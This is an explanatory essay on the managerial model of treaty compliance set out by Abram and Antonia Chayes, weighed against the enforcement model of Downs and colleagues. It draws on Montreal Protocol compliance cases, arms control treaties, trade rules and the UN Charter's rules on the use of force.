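# The managerial model of treaty compliance and deliberate decisions to use military force

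## What is the managerial model, and what view was it written against?

The managerial model is a theory of why states keep their treaties and why they sometimes fail to. It holds that most breaches are unintended, and the other parties to a treaty do better to treat a breach as a shared problem than as an offence to punish. Two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, set out the model in an article, *On Compliance* (1993), and expanded it in a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995).

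The managerial model is an answer to the old question of why a state would keep a treaty promise that has become inconvenient when nobody can force it to. International law has no police force, and an international court can settle a dispute between states only if those states consent. Yet governments go on making treaties, and their officials mostly assume that the other side will comply. Chayes and Chayes cite a count of 10,189 United States treaties and other international agreements between 1789 and 1979, of which 8,955 date from 1933 or later.

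Compliance here means conduct that conforms to a rule the state has accepted, whatever the state's reason for conforming. States can comply with a treaty that still fails to achieve its purpose. The parties to the international whaling convention stayed within the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Both authors had served in government. Abram Chayes (1922–2000) was Legal Adviser to the State Department under President Kennedy, including during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and later taught at Harvard Law School. Antonia Handler Chayes, born in 1929, had been Under Secretary of the Air Force and was a consultant to a dispute-resolution firm in Boston when *On Compliance* appeared. They wrote about regulatory treaties, which are agreements on arms control, trade, money or the environment that officials have to operate for years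 after the signing. A decision to bomb another country is only marginally part of that subject, and it is a hard case for a theory built around unintended breaches because governments rarely make such a decision by accident.

### The enforcement model

The managerial model was written against an old view that states keep treaties only while doing so serves their interests. Machiavelli advised that a prudent ruler should not keep his word once it would damage him. Hans Morgenthau, a leading twentieth-century realist (realists explain the conduct of states by power and interest), wrote that states keep their bargains as long as it is in their interest. According to Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, the dominance of realism after the Second World War had pushed the study of compliance to the margins. There is little to study about compliance if treaties only record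 what states would do anyway.

Later realists added to the calculation that a state may keep a treaty so that others will keep it too, or to protect its reputation as a reliable partner. Chayes and Chayes accept that these interests exist but think realism loses much of its power by including them. Once reputation counts as an interest, almost any act of compliance can be explained as self-interest.

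The enforcement model applies this outlook to the drafting of treaties. Under this model, states keep burdensome commitments only when breaking them would bring a large enough penalty. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give the model a precise form. Two states, A and B, sign a treaty, and A begins by observing it. If B cheats, even modestly, A stops observing the treaty for a fixed number of periods, then resumes. In the harshest version, which game theorists call the "grim strategy", A never resumes.

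The threat works if the punishment costs B at least as much as B could gain by cheating. Let *g* be the gain from cheating once, *l* the loss that B suffers in each period of punishment, *T* the number of those periods, and *d* the discount factor, meaning the weight that B gives today to a loss one period away. B then has no reason to cheat when

*g* ≤ *l* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*^*T*)

Downs and colleagues set *d* at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 per cent. Suppose each period of punishment sets B back by half of what it gains from cheating. After discounting, two periods bring losses equal to about 93 per cent of the gain, so B still comes out ahead. Three bring losses equal to about 135 per cent, so B does better by complying. The penalty has to outweigh B's gain, regardless of the size of the offence or the harm done to A.

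### The case against sanctions

Politicians and academics who think this way look for treaties with "teeth", meaning military or economic sanctions for violators. In the first part of *The New Sovereignty*, Chayes and Chayes argue that this search is misconceived. They examine the sanctions that treaties provide for, the suspension or expulsion of members, and the penalties that single states impose on their own. They conclude that treaties seldom grant the authority to impose sanctions, that states with this authority seldom use it, and that sanctions are "likely to be ineffective" when they do. They call the effort to write deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time", a line quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006).

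Several reasons support this verdict. Sanctions hurt the state that imposes them, and the harm accumulates with repeated use. Organising them generally takes a great power willing to lead, and one is seldom available, so sanctions reach only some violators. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions tend to succeed against poor and politically weak countries, so the authors find their legitimacy as a tool of treaty enforcement "deeply suspect". Retaliation is also risky because a government may need support next year from the state it punishes today, and a quarrel over a technical lapse can set off a long exchange of reprisals that does more harm than the lapse did.

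Reading treaties shows how often they grant a power to punish, but how well punishment works is harder to settle, and the 1993 article contains cases that suggest it can work. The International Whaling Commission had urged Japan for years, without result, to join a temporary halt to whaling; Japan agreed when the United States threatened trade sanctions. American hints of trade sanctions were also part of the pressure that brought Japan into the ban on trading ivory. These cases fit the complaint that enforcement depends on whether a great power cares, but they count against the claim that it does not work. The rare use of sanctions is also weaker evidence for that claim than it seems, because a threat that deters everybody never has to be carried out.

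Chayes and Chayes also had a practical objection. On the realist premise, the only way to improve compliance is to penalize breaches, which in practice means economic or military sanctions. Analysts who start from that premise therefore focus on sanctions, which governments seldom use, and neglect the reporting, consultation and argument that take up officials' time.

### Three grounds for expecting states to comply

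Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes replace the realist premise with a "propensity to comply", meaning that states normally follow the treaties they have joined. They attribute this propensity to efficiency, interests and norms, but acknowledge that these do not guarantee compliance in any particular case.

Complying with a treaty is efficient because governments are short of staff, expertise and attention. They do not reassess whether a treaty is worth keeping each time an official has to act under it, since following the rule takes less effort unless circumstances have plainly changed. Organisation theory supports the same conclusion. Herbert Simon argued that organisations deal with problems as they arise and choose a familiar response rather than search for the best possible one, which he called "satisficing". Ministries run on standing procedures, and a treaty in force becomes one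 of them. An official who dislikes the treaty will usually argue about what its words mean, because anyone who proposes open violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".

The efficiency argument applies best to routine business. According to this argument, governments save their analytical effort for the most urgent matters, and few things are more urgent than a decision to use force. A cabinet making that decision is therefore likely to recalculate the costs and benefits of complying with a treaty, even though it would be inefficient to do so in routine matters.

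The argument from interests begins with consent. Under international law, a treaty binds a state only if the state agrees to it, so a government can stay out of one that does not suit it. Even victors in war seem to value formal consent: after the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council insisted that Iraq accept the terms of the ceasefire resolution. Chayes and Chayes put more weight on what happens before a treaty is signed. When the United States prepared for the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the State Department drafted a position and then had to clear it with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the environment and space agencies, the budget office, the trade representative and several others. Governments then negotiate with one another, sometimes for years; the talks on the law of the sea took more than a decade. During this process, officials work out what their country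 wants and may change their minds about it. Many of them will later have to run the treaty, and will find it personally embarrassing to breach rules they helped to write.

"On Compliance" therefore argues that widespread violation of a treaty usually points to a bargain that did not reflect the interests of the states living under it. It concedes that power shapes the bargain, as when the United States, which had sponsored the law of the sea negotiations, wrecked the result after a new administration found it unacceptable. It also concedes that a state's incentives may have changed by the time it has to perform, but answers that a promise changes the later calculation because other governments have come to count on it. Importantly for questions of war, it admits that states may know they can break their commitments "in a crunch", even though they do not negotiate with routine violation in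 mind.

The last ground, norms, is a felt duty to obey, which lawyers express in the maxim *pacta sunt servanda* (treaties are to be obeyed). The article's best example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Without the treaty, a Soviet missile defence system would have been a lawful military move, and the United States would have responded with its own system or some other measured step. Building the same system in violation of the treaty would have provoked hostility "across the board" and put cooperation of every kind at risk for a long time.

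A realist could accept all of this and treat the hostility as just another consequence that a state weighs before breaking a treaty. Chayes and Chayes would reply that the hostility still needs explaining, because the concrete and the radars are the same whether or not building them breaks a promise. Their strongest circumstantial evidence for a sense of obligation is the care that states take over treaty texts. Foreign ministries would hardly spend years on the wording if they thought it bound nobody. This shows that governments expect a treaty to constrain them and others, but not whether they are constrained by duty or by fear of the consequences, since a government that worried only about its reputation would negotiate just as hard.

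### An assumption chosen for its usefulness

Chayes and Chayes do not base this view on a count of treaties kept and broken, and they deny that anyone has made such a count or could. Louis Henkin, an American scholar of international law, wrote in a much-repeated sentence that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" and meet nearly all their obligations, with only rare lapses. Chayes and Chayes share his outlook but remark that, so far as they know, nobody has supplied evidence for the sentence. They ask how one would score Iraq, which by their account had invaded Iran and Kuwait but had always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Counted by border, Iraq complied in three cases out of five. Counting by year or by lives lost would give a very different result, and no rule determines which count is right.

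Chayes and Chayes think the realist claim is no easier to establish. To test whether states keep treaties only when it suits them, a researcher would need a measure of interest that was not inferred from the states' conduct, and they do not think one exists. They therefore treat both positions as starting assumptions and judge each by whether it helps with the task at hand. They allow that the realist assumption may be useful for modelling the abstract structure of a conflict. But they wanted to know how to improve compliance, and for that they preferred the assumption on which most practitioners already work.

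Critics have sometimes treated this assumption as a finding. Downs and colleagues describe the bedrock of the "managerial school" as "the finding" that compliance is generally good. They were describing a group of writers, some of whom may have claimed this, but the 1993 article says in its opening pages that the general level of compliance cannot be verified. Lists of kept or broken treaties neither confirm nor refute an assumption of this kind.

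The authors write that a "passing familiarity with foreign affairs" suggests that wilful violation is infrequent, and they trace most other breaches to unclear terms, weak capacity and the time lag between a promise and its performance. A passing familiarity is weak evidence for how often governments break treaties on purpose. In a footnote, they also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. That count covers only one country and doesn't show how often it chose to comply. The authors expect deliberate breaches from time to time and reserve coercion for egregious cases.

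### What the UN Charter requires

The rules that govern a decision to use force are themselves treaty rules, set out in the United Nations Charter, signed in 1945. Article 2(3) requires members to settle their disputes by peaceful means. Article 2(4) requires them to refrain from the "threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state, or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. A threat alone can therefore break the rule, which protects non-member states as well as members.

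Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A state does not need permission before it acts, but it must immediately report its actions to the Council in a letter known as an Article 51 report. The article does not mention attacks that a government expects but that have not begun, so its wording does not expressly support a preventive strike, meaning one intended to stop a danger that may arise later.

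The Charter is also one of the few treaties that provide for coercive enforcement. Under Articles 39 to 42, the Council may identify a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, cut off trade and communications with the state responsible, and, if that is not enough, send forces against it. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

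## Why do states break treaties, on this account, and what is the remedy?

If governments normally mean to keep their treaties, something other than calculation must explain the many apparent breaches. Chayes and Chayes name three causes (unclear terms, weak capacity and time lag) and offer a remedy other than punishment for each.

### Unclear terms, weak capacity and delay

Treaty language is often ambiguous because drafters cannot foresee every case. When they do foresee a quarrel, they may choose wording that each side can read in its own way. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water filled two or three pages, whereas the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty was the size of a telephone book. Greater detail solves only part of the problem, because a long list of prohibitions lets states argue that anything missing from it is allowed. Since states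 seldom have to take such a dispute to court, a government acting in good faith can hold to its own reading and try to persuade the others.

Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with the steel trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the period, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers pressed the Nixon administration for protection from Japanese competition, its trade lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which private Japanese producers promised to limit their sales to the United States. The United States imposed no quota, though the producers might well have expected one if they had refused. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether the arrangement violated GATT.

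The example fits poorly with the idea of unintended breach. Washington's lawyers knew what GATT prohibited and designed something that worked much like a quota without being one. "Ambiguity" therefore covers deliberate efforts to get round a rule as well as honest confusion about it. The authors partly concede this in a footnote, arguing that governments often offer rival interpretations in good faith but acknowledging that good faith and evasion are often mixed.

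Weak capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change what private people and firms do. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent is harder to keep because private firms and motorists produce much of the gas. The government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, and then find the engineers, inspectors and money to make polluters obey. It may take every formal step and still miss the target. Rich countries can also fail to control private firms. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where governments presumably had the will and the means to control such exports.

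The time lag arises because regulatory treaties require changes in whole industries, so compliance measured soon after signature can look worse than it will turn out to be. Drafters allow for this with transitional periods, as in the agreement that set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1945. They may also begin with a framework treaty that requires little and tighten it through later protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required states only to cooperate on research, information and policy concerning the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required them to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy ozone, by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC consumption entirely by 2000. Developing countries received a grace period in which they could increase their use before any limits applied, according to the Earth Negotiations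 Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement gases that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

Chayes and Chayes regard human rights treaties as an extreme case of time lag, but they admit that some governments joined with no serious intention of complying. The time-lag explanation is hardest to check here, because in the early years an insincere government can look much the same from outside as a slow one.

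### Excuses and remedies

As lawyers, the authors prefer to call the three causes "defences". A defendant in court may admit an act and offer a reason that excuses it. Similarly, when other parties question their conduct, governments argue that the text allows it, that they lacked the means to do better, or that they need more time. The defence must be made in good faith. If the other parties accept it, the conduct is not, strictly speaking, a violation.

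The claim that wilful violation is rare makes sense only if it refers to apparent breaches, before anyone has ruled on the excuses. Once the parties have excused the honest failures, the remaining violations will mostly be deliberate. The ruling is also left to other governments, which may have their own reasons for being lenient.

The remedy for ambiguity is a better way of settling disputes, which need not be a court. The IMF's governing body, for example, has the power to interpret the IMF agreement, and it settled whether the Fund could attach economic conditions to its lending. The remedy for weak capacity is technical and financial help.

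Transparency is a less direct remedy for time lag, since publishing figures does not speed up the conversion of a factory. Regular reporting does let other parties see whether a government is using the time it has been given, and on this account that should bring national policy into line over the years. How easily others can check compliance depends on the rule. From 1954, treaties limited the oil that tankers could discharge with their ballast water, but nobody could easily check what a captain did at sea, and successively stricter limits achieved little. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the oil and water apart. Shipping authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and compliance came close to 100 per cent.

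### Reporting under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol illustrates both the diagnosis and the remedy. Its limits are percentages of past consumption, so each party must report baseline and annual figures for its production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. By May 1991, nearly four years after the protocol was signed, only about half the members had fully reported their annual CFC consumption.

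The parties to the Montreal Protocol asked a group of experts why some countries had not reported their data. In December 1990 the group concluded that countries "lack knowledge and technical expertise necessary to provide or collect" the data. Most of the countries that had not reported were developing ones, and most of those could not do so without help. On the enforcement model, an observer might have suspected that their governments were hiding something. The parties had also agreed in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Chayes and Chayes describe the Protocol as the first treaty whose parties agreed to provide significant aid of this kind. The Fund paid for national programmes that gathered or estimated the baseline figures and trained officials to report in later years.

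Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, studied how well this worked between 1990 and 1995. The parties had set up an Implementation Committee, which now has ten member governments, to deal with breaches. In 1993 it invited nine countries to explain why they had persistently failed to report their baseline figures. Six came, and five countries supplied the figures at the meeting or shortly before it. Victor thinks the invitation helped by setting a deadline, but he found that money from the Fund had helped far more. By the end of his study, every developing country with a long-standing funded programme had reported its baseline.

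Both findings fit the managerial model, but Victor also describes a case that fits its rival. In 1994 the parties agreed to cut off funding to countries that had not reported their baseline figures within a year of having their funded programmes approved and their administrative capacity-building projects in place. The committee then recommended that Mauritania lose the status that entitled it to aid, and Mauritania sent its figures within days. A lack of capacity can hardly have been the only reason it had still not reported by then. Victor concludes that the committee's "soft" methods worked better because they had a "hard" edge. This conclusion rests on very few cases, and he acknowledges that the deterrent effect of such threats is difficult to prove.

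Annual reporting improved slowly. In 1995 about half the parties had still not reported their figures for 1993. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), every party had reported for all years up to 2023, and all of the 198 except Armenia had reported for 2024. Funding, questioning and the threat of losing aid were all in use during these decades, so the improvement cannot be credited to assistance alone. Some critics also argue that compliance was easy because the ozone treaty required little.

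A complete set of reports may still be wrong. Victor found that the committee pursued missing data but did not check the accuracy of what governments submitted, although it had the authority to do so. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a more recent discrepancy involving HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. Scientific panels told the parties in 2025 that atmospheric measurements implied emissions 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes higher than reports and estimates could account for. The panels could not explain the gap. Self-reporting gives other governments something to examine, but in this case independent measurements were needed to reveal the discrepancy.

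### How the non-compliance procedure works

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the rules for handling breaches. A case can begin in three ways. One party may submit a complaint about another, with supporting information. The secretariat may notice from the data that a party is possibly in breach and ask its government to explain. A government may also report itself if it finds it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". The committee tries to establish the facts and causes, seeks an "amicable solution" that respects the treaty, and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which decides what to do. A committee member involved in a case may not help draft the recommendation on it.

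The first formal cases came in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine gave notice that they expected to miss the 1996 deadline for ending nearly all use of CFCs. They wanted the full meeting to grant them five more years, but their request went to the committee, which refused to tailor the treaty to them. It asked Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, which had the greatest difficulty, for plans to return to compliance, with regular reviews. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, made its aid to the three depend on the committee's approval. Russia had failed to answer repeated requests for even estimated baseline figures, and it supplied the full data only when the committee would not approve its plan without them. Victor therefore does not regard these self-reports as entirely voluntary.

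Most recent cases look like the honest failures that the managerial model predicts. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat records that Zambia appeared to have exceeded its HFC limit because its officials had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and again as their ingredients. The corrected figures were within the limit. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where tourism was driving up demand for cooling, consumed 45,975 tonnes of HFCs in 2024, measured by their warming effect, against a limit of 25,280. It proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The parties rejected that date as too distant, and the government then submitted a plan to comply by 2027.

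Israel's case is harder to classify. In 2024 it consumed 4.33 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weighted by the damage they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.60. HCFCs are transitional substitutes for CFCs, and Israel used them in older cooling systems. In November 2023, during an armed conflict, the government had issued a temporary order lifting its import limits for critical defence and medical uses. It reported the excess itself, explained that it had no feasible alternatives, and submitted a plan. In 2025 its consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes, well inside the limit. The order was still a choice to put military and medical needs ahead of an import limit, and the committee handled it through the same procedure it uses for governments that have tried to comply and failed. A managerial procedure can evidently work for a deliberate breach when the government admits to it, regards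 it as temporary and wants to return to compliance.

### The acceptable level of compliance

None of these excesses threatened the ozone treaty. Chayes and Chayes explain this by comparing treaties to speed limits. Drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police seldom pursue anyone within that margin. The authorities aim to limit speeding, not to make every driver obey. Parties to a treaty likewise have an acceptable level of compliance, the amount of deviation they will tolerate before they think the treaty is in danger.

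The level of compliance expected differs from treaty to treaty and may change over time. Under most agreements, governments treat a late report as a technical lapse. They worked much harder at reporting under the Montreal Protocol because the treaty could not function without the figures. Treaties on national security generally call for stricter compliance because each side has more to lose if the other breaks them. In the 1970s, for example, American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building plants that could have extracted nuclear material from spent fuel. Even so, American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet breaches of arms control treaties without making any serious move to withdraw.

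An economist would set the level of compliance by increasing spending on enforcement until the last unit spent cost as much as the extra compliance was worth. Chayes and Chayes reply that nobody can measure either quantity, so governments settle the matter politically, and the same interests are involved as when they negotiated the treaty. Pressure for better compliance tends to grow when committed states fear that the treaty is close to collapse. It may also come from campaigning organisations or from a government that wants a higher standard than the rest, as the Netherlands often has on European pollution. Campaigning organisations did not apply this pressure in the early ozone procedure. Victor found that the committee had kept environmental groups out of its meetings and that the groups paid little attention to its reports.

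The speed-limit comparison explains why a treaty can survive many breaches, but it gives no independent way to tell whether the treaty is working well. If the acceptable level of compliance is whatever the parties accept, their tolerance may reflect indifference, or fear of a powerful offender, as easily as confidence in the treaty. Under the managerial model, breaches also differ in seriousness, and a treaty might collapse once enough states defect or after a single egregious violation by a major power.

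### Jawboning and the egregious case

Chayes and Chayes describe "jawboning", which combines dispute settlement, assistance and transparency, as the characteristic form of international enforcement. It relies on the practical need of a government under suspicion to explain itself. Other parties ask for its reasons and examine them in public and in private. If the government argues that the text is unclear, they work towards an agreed reading. If it lacks money or expertise, they offer help, and if it needs time, they agree a timetable and ask for progress reports. Many cases end at one of these stages because the failure was honest and the government has corrected it or been excused. If the conduct continues after no excuses remain, the government must either conform or openly defy a rule whose meaning is now clear. Chayes and Chayes's main example is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which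 Moscow agreed to eliminate after years of argument.

North Korea's use of HCFCs shows how the process can stall. After exceeding its limit in 2019, the country submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023. It was supposed to produce no HCFCs that year but produced 24.77 tonnes, again weighted by the damage to ozone. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* lists five recommendations in which the committee asked for explanations or a new plan, and three decisions in which the full meeting warned of stronger measures. North Korea kept reporting its data but did not explain them. In November 2025 the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs with it, the first time they had used their power to suspend rights under the treaty.

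The following month, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, North Korea wrote that its plan had always depended on the return of foreign equipment and technical aid, which it had not received. In July 2026 its diplomats added that UN Security Council sanctions had blocked the aid. Two UN agencies that had worked in the country confirmed that the sanctions had halted their projects there. The Multilateral Fund had earlier approved about $23.6 million for North Korea (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXII/6*), so help had been available before the sanctions.

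North Korea could thus plausibly argue that it had been unable to comply, but it had not done so through years of questioning. Its letter came soon after the suspension of trade, but the economic pressure was probably slight, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to the country after 2021. The case also complicates the choice between penalties and assistance, because the Security Council's sanctions had removed North Korea's means of complying with an unrelated treaty. In July 2026 the committee returned to a managerial approach while the suspension remained in force. It asked the secretariat to find a reliable channel of communication, work out what aid the sanctions would permit, and consider holding an online workshop for North Korean officials.

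Chayes and Chayes think that states occasionally violate treaties wilfully, and that this is most likely when the circumstances behind a bargain have changed significantly. They also accept that a government may sign a human rights treaty to please an audience at home or abroad. But they regard noncompliance as "endemic rather than deliberate", so they give less weight to formal enforcement, and even to informal coercion, "except in egregious cases".

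Chayes and Chayes do not define an egregious case or explain who should decide that one has occurred. In practice, wilful breaches have to be identified through jawboning, the effort to talk a state into complying. A breach is shown to be wilful if it continues after the state has run out of excuses. This takes time, and it requires a government that is willing to keep answering. Chayes and Chayes call open defiance "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state", and this discomfort is the last pressure available under the model before coercion.

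## Does high compliance show that penalties are unnecessary?

Chayes and Chayes put little weight on coercion, partly because most governments seem to comply without it. Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is generally high and penalties are rare, but they argue that this is because governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A government gains almost nothing by breaking such a treaty, so even a faint threat deters it. Governments would have more to gain by breaking more ambitious treaties, so their compliance with modest ones doesn't show that they would keep ambitious ones.

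### Selection and the school orchestra

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story about a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. Her own district has reduced orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent, while a rival district has kept up its support. She attends fifteen concerts in each, finds few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals do nothing for an orchestra. But an orchestra short of rehearsal time can avoid embarrassing itself by playing Haydn rather than Mahler, so the number of mistakes means little unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

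Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break constantly, so the treaties in force are not a fair sample of the treaties they might have made. Social scientists call this a selection problem. A high rate of compliance could mean that states keep any promise they make, with or without penalties, but it could equally mean that they promise only what they would do without penalties.

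Chayes and Chayes expect states to comply with treaties because states consent to them and shape them to their interests through long negotiation. A critic can answer that a treaty fitted so closely to existing interests changes very little. The two sides therefore disagree less about existing treaties than about more demanding ones that governments have not yet written.

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, separates compliance from effectiveness, the degree to which a rule brings about the desired change in behaviour. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges many states not to build nuclear weapons, which they were not building anyway. The states of the former Soviet Union complied perfectly with many environmental treaties in the 1990s because economic collapse had cut their pollution. Low compliance can also mislead, since a demanding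 treaty that many parties fail to meet may still change behaviour more than an easy one with full compliance. Even the near-perfect record under the whaling quotas was partly false. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures and may have far exceeded its limits.

High compliance may also reflect which states choose to join a treaty. Ratification usually takes some political effort at home, often including a vote in the legislature, and governments that mean to comply are more willing to make that effort. A treaty may therefore attract states that would have behaved well without it, as Simmons explains in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010). She regards the statistical methods for dealing with this problem as highly imperfect.

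### Depth of cooperation

To compare treaties fairly, Downs and colleagues needed an equivalent of musical difficulty. They chose depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For a pollution treaty, depth is the gap between the emissions it permits and those that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the position at signature or from the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude.

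How much a treaty appears to require can depend on the estimate of what a country would have done without it. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a gas when it signs a treaty, its emissions have been falling by 2 tonnes a year, and the treaty limits it to 80 tonnes in ten years' time. If the estimate is that emissions would have stayed at 100 tonnes, the treaty requires a cut of 20 tonnes. If the estimate is that the decline would have continued, the treaty requires no extra cut, because emissions would have reached 80 tonnes anyway.

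### The tariff game

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading states to show why depth should matter. The states face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if they both lower their tariffs than if neither does, but each does best by keeping its own tariffs high while the other lowers its tariffs. Without a treaty, both charge tariffs of 100 per cent. The treaty requires equal cuts, and a state that breaks it faces a return to high tariffs for a set number of periods.

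Deeper tariff cuts bring larger benefits to both states, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs the threat of a two-period punishment, and deeper treaties need longer punishments. Even a threat to punish for ever can support a cut of no more than 37.19 per cent, so a treaty to halve tariffs would fail in this model even if both states wanted it.

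The ceiling follows from the rule that a state must lose at least as much from punishment as it could gain by cheating. Because later losses are discounted, even an endless punishment imposes a limited total loss, equal to the loss in a single period multiplied by *d* / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor. When *d* is 0.95, this multiplier is 19, so no length of punishment can deter a state whose gain from cheating is more than 19 times its loss in a single period. The figures in this table are invented and do not come from the tariff model.

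| Invented treaty | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each period of punishment | Shortest punishment that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 4 | 4 | 2 periods (discounted loss of 7.4) |
| Deeper | 40 | 8 | 6 periods (discounted loss of 40.3) |
| Deepest | 200 | 10 | None (endless punishment costs only 190) |

If a government discounts the future more heavily, with *d* at 0.8, the multiplier is only 4. The treaty in the middle row then fails too, because the gain from cheating is 5 times the loss in a single period. A government may care this little about later losses if it expects to lose power soon or believes an attack cannot wait.

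The figure of 37.19 per cent depends on the model's assumed payoffs and discount factor. The link between depth and punishment is more general, but it holds only where a state has something to gain by cheating. States that agree on procedures for bank transfers or for emergencies at sea gain nothing if they alone depart from them. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer in important areas of regulation than game theorists assume. They see no direct way to find out, because it is hard to observe how much a government values each outcome.

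The dispute is partly about what counts as "enforcement". International lawyers tend to look for penalties written into a treaty, whereas Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, includes anything that a government expects to suffer for a breach, such as a withheld loan, exclusion from other agreements or a loss of reputation. By this definition, the hostility "across the board" that Chayes and Chayes expected to follow a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is enforcement. The broad definition is closer to how governments behave, but the complaint that Chayes and Chayes made about later versions of realism, that they explain too much, could also be made about it.

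### Arms control, ozone and trade

Downs and colleagues looked for shallow treaties among the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at the existing number, plus those the Soviet Union was already building. Both sides could still add missiles on submarines. SALT II, signed in 1979, reduced the number of launchers and bombers but allowed a 40 per cent increase by 1985 in land-based missiles carrying several warheads. With the permitted cruise missiles included, the total number of nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

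Three later treaties required much deeper arms cuts. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated intermediate- and shorter-range missiles in Europe, and the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) sharply reduced non-nuclear forces. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut long-range delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent. None provided for enforcement, so they look like evidence for the managerial model.

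Downs and colleagues accept that some deep treaties need little enforcement, but they doubt that these three were as deep as they seem. Depth is measured against what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties, and the Soviet political system was disappearing. They compare this to measuring NATO's achievement by the difference between Germany's conduct during and after the Second World War. The objection is fair for START, which was signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, which was signed in 1987, when few people expected the collapse. The INF Treaty also relied heavily on inspection, which is a managerial instrument. However, either side could have answered cheating by rebuilding its missiles, which is a penalty in Downs's broad sense.

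The same critics think that the Montreal Protocol, a favourite example among supporters of the managerial model, was shallow too. They cite economists who concluded that it largely formalised cuts in CFCs that producers were already willing to make, and add that most of the reduction came before ratification. According to Downs, American chemical companies such as DuPont had quickly developed substitutes and therefore had a commercial reason to lobby for the treaty.

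This criticism fits the original promise to halve consumption better than it fits the later ban, which cost so much that developing countries needed outside money to comply. A defender of the managerial model can fairly call the ban deep cooperation, though the parties could also withhold the money, as they threatened to do with Mauritania.

Trade is a better test in one respect, because the rules in a single field became stricter over time. Under GATT, a government that lost a case could veto the ruling against it, and the members used sanctions only once. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over GATT's work in 1995, removed many more trade barriers. Members also agreed that rulings would take effect unless every member objected, and that retaliation would follow if the offender neither withdrew the measure nor provided compensation. European governments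 likewise strengthened their common court's power to punish breaches when they deepened their integration in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Downs and colleagues infer from the WTO's negotiating history that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement.

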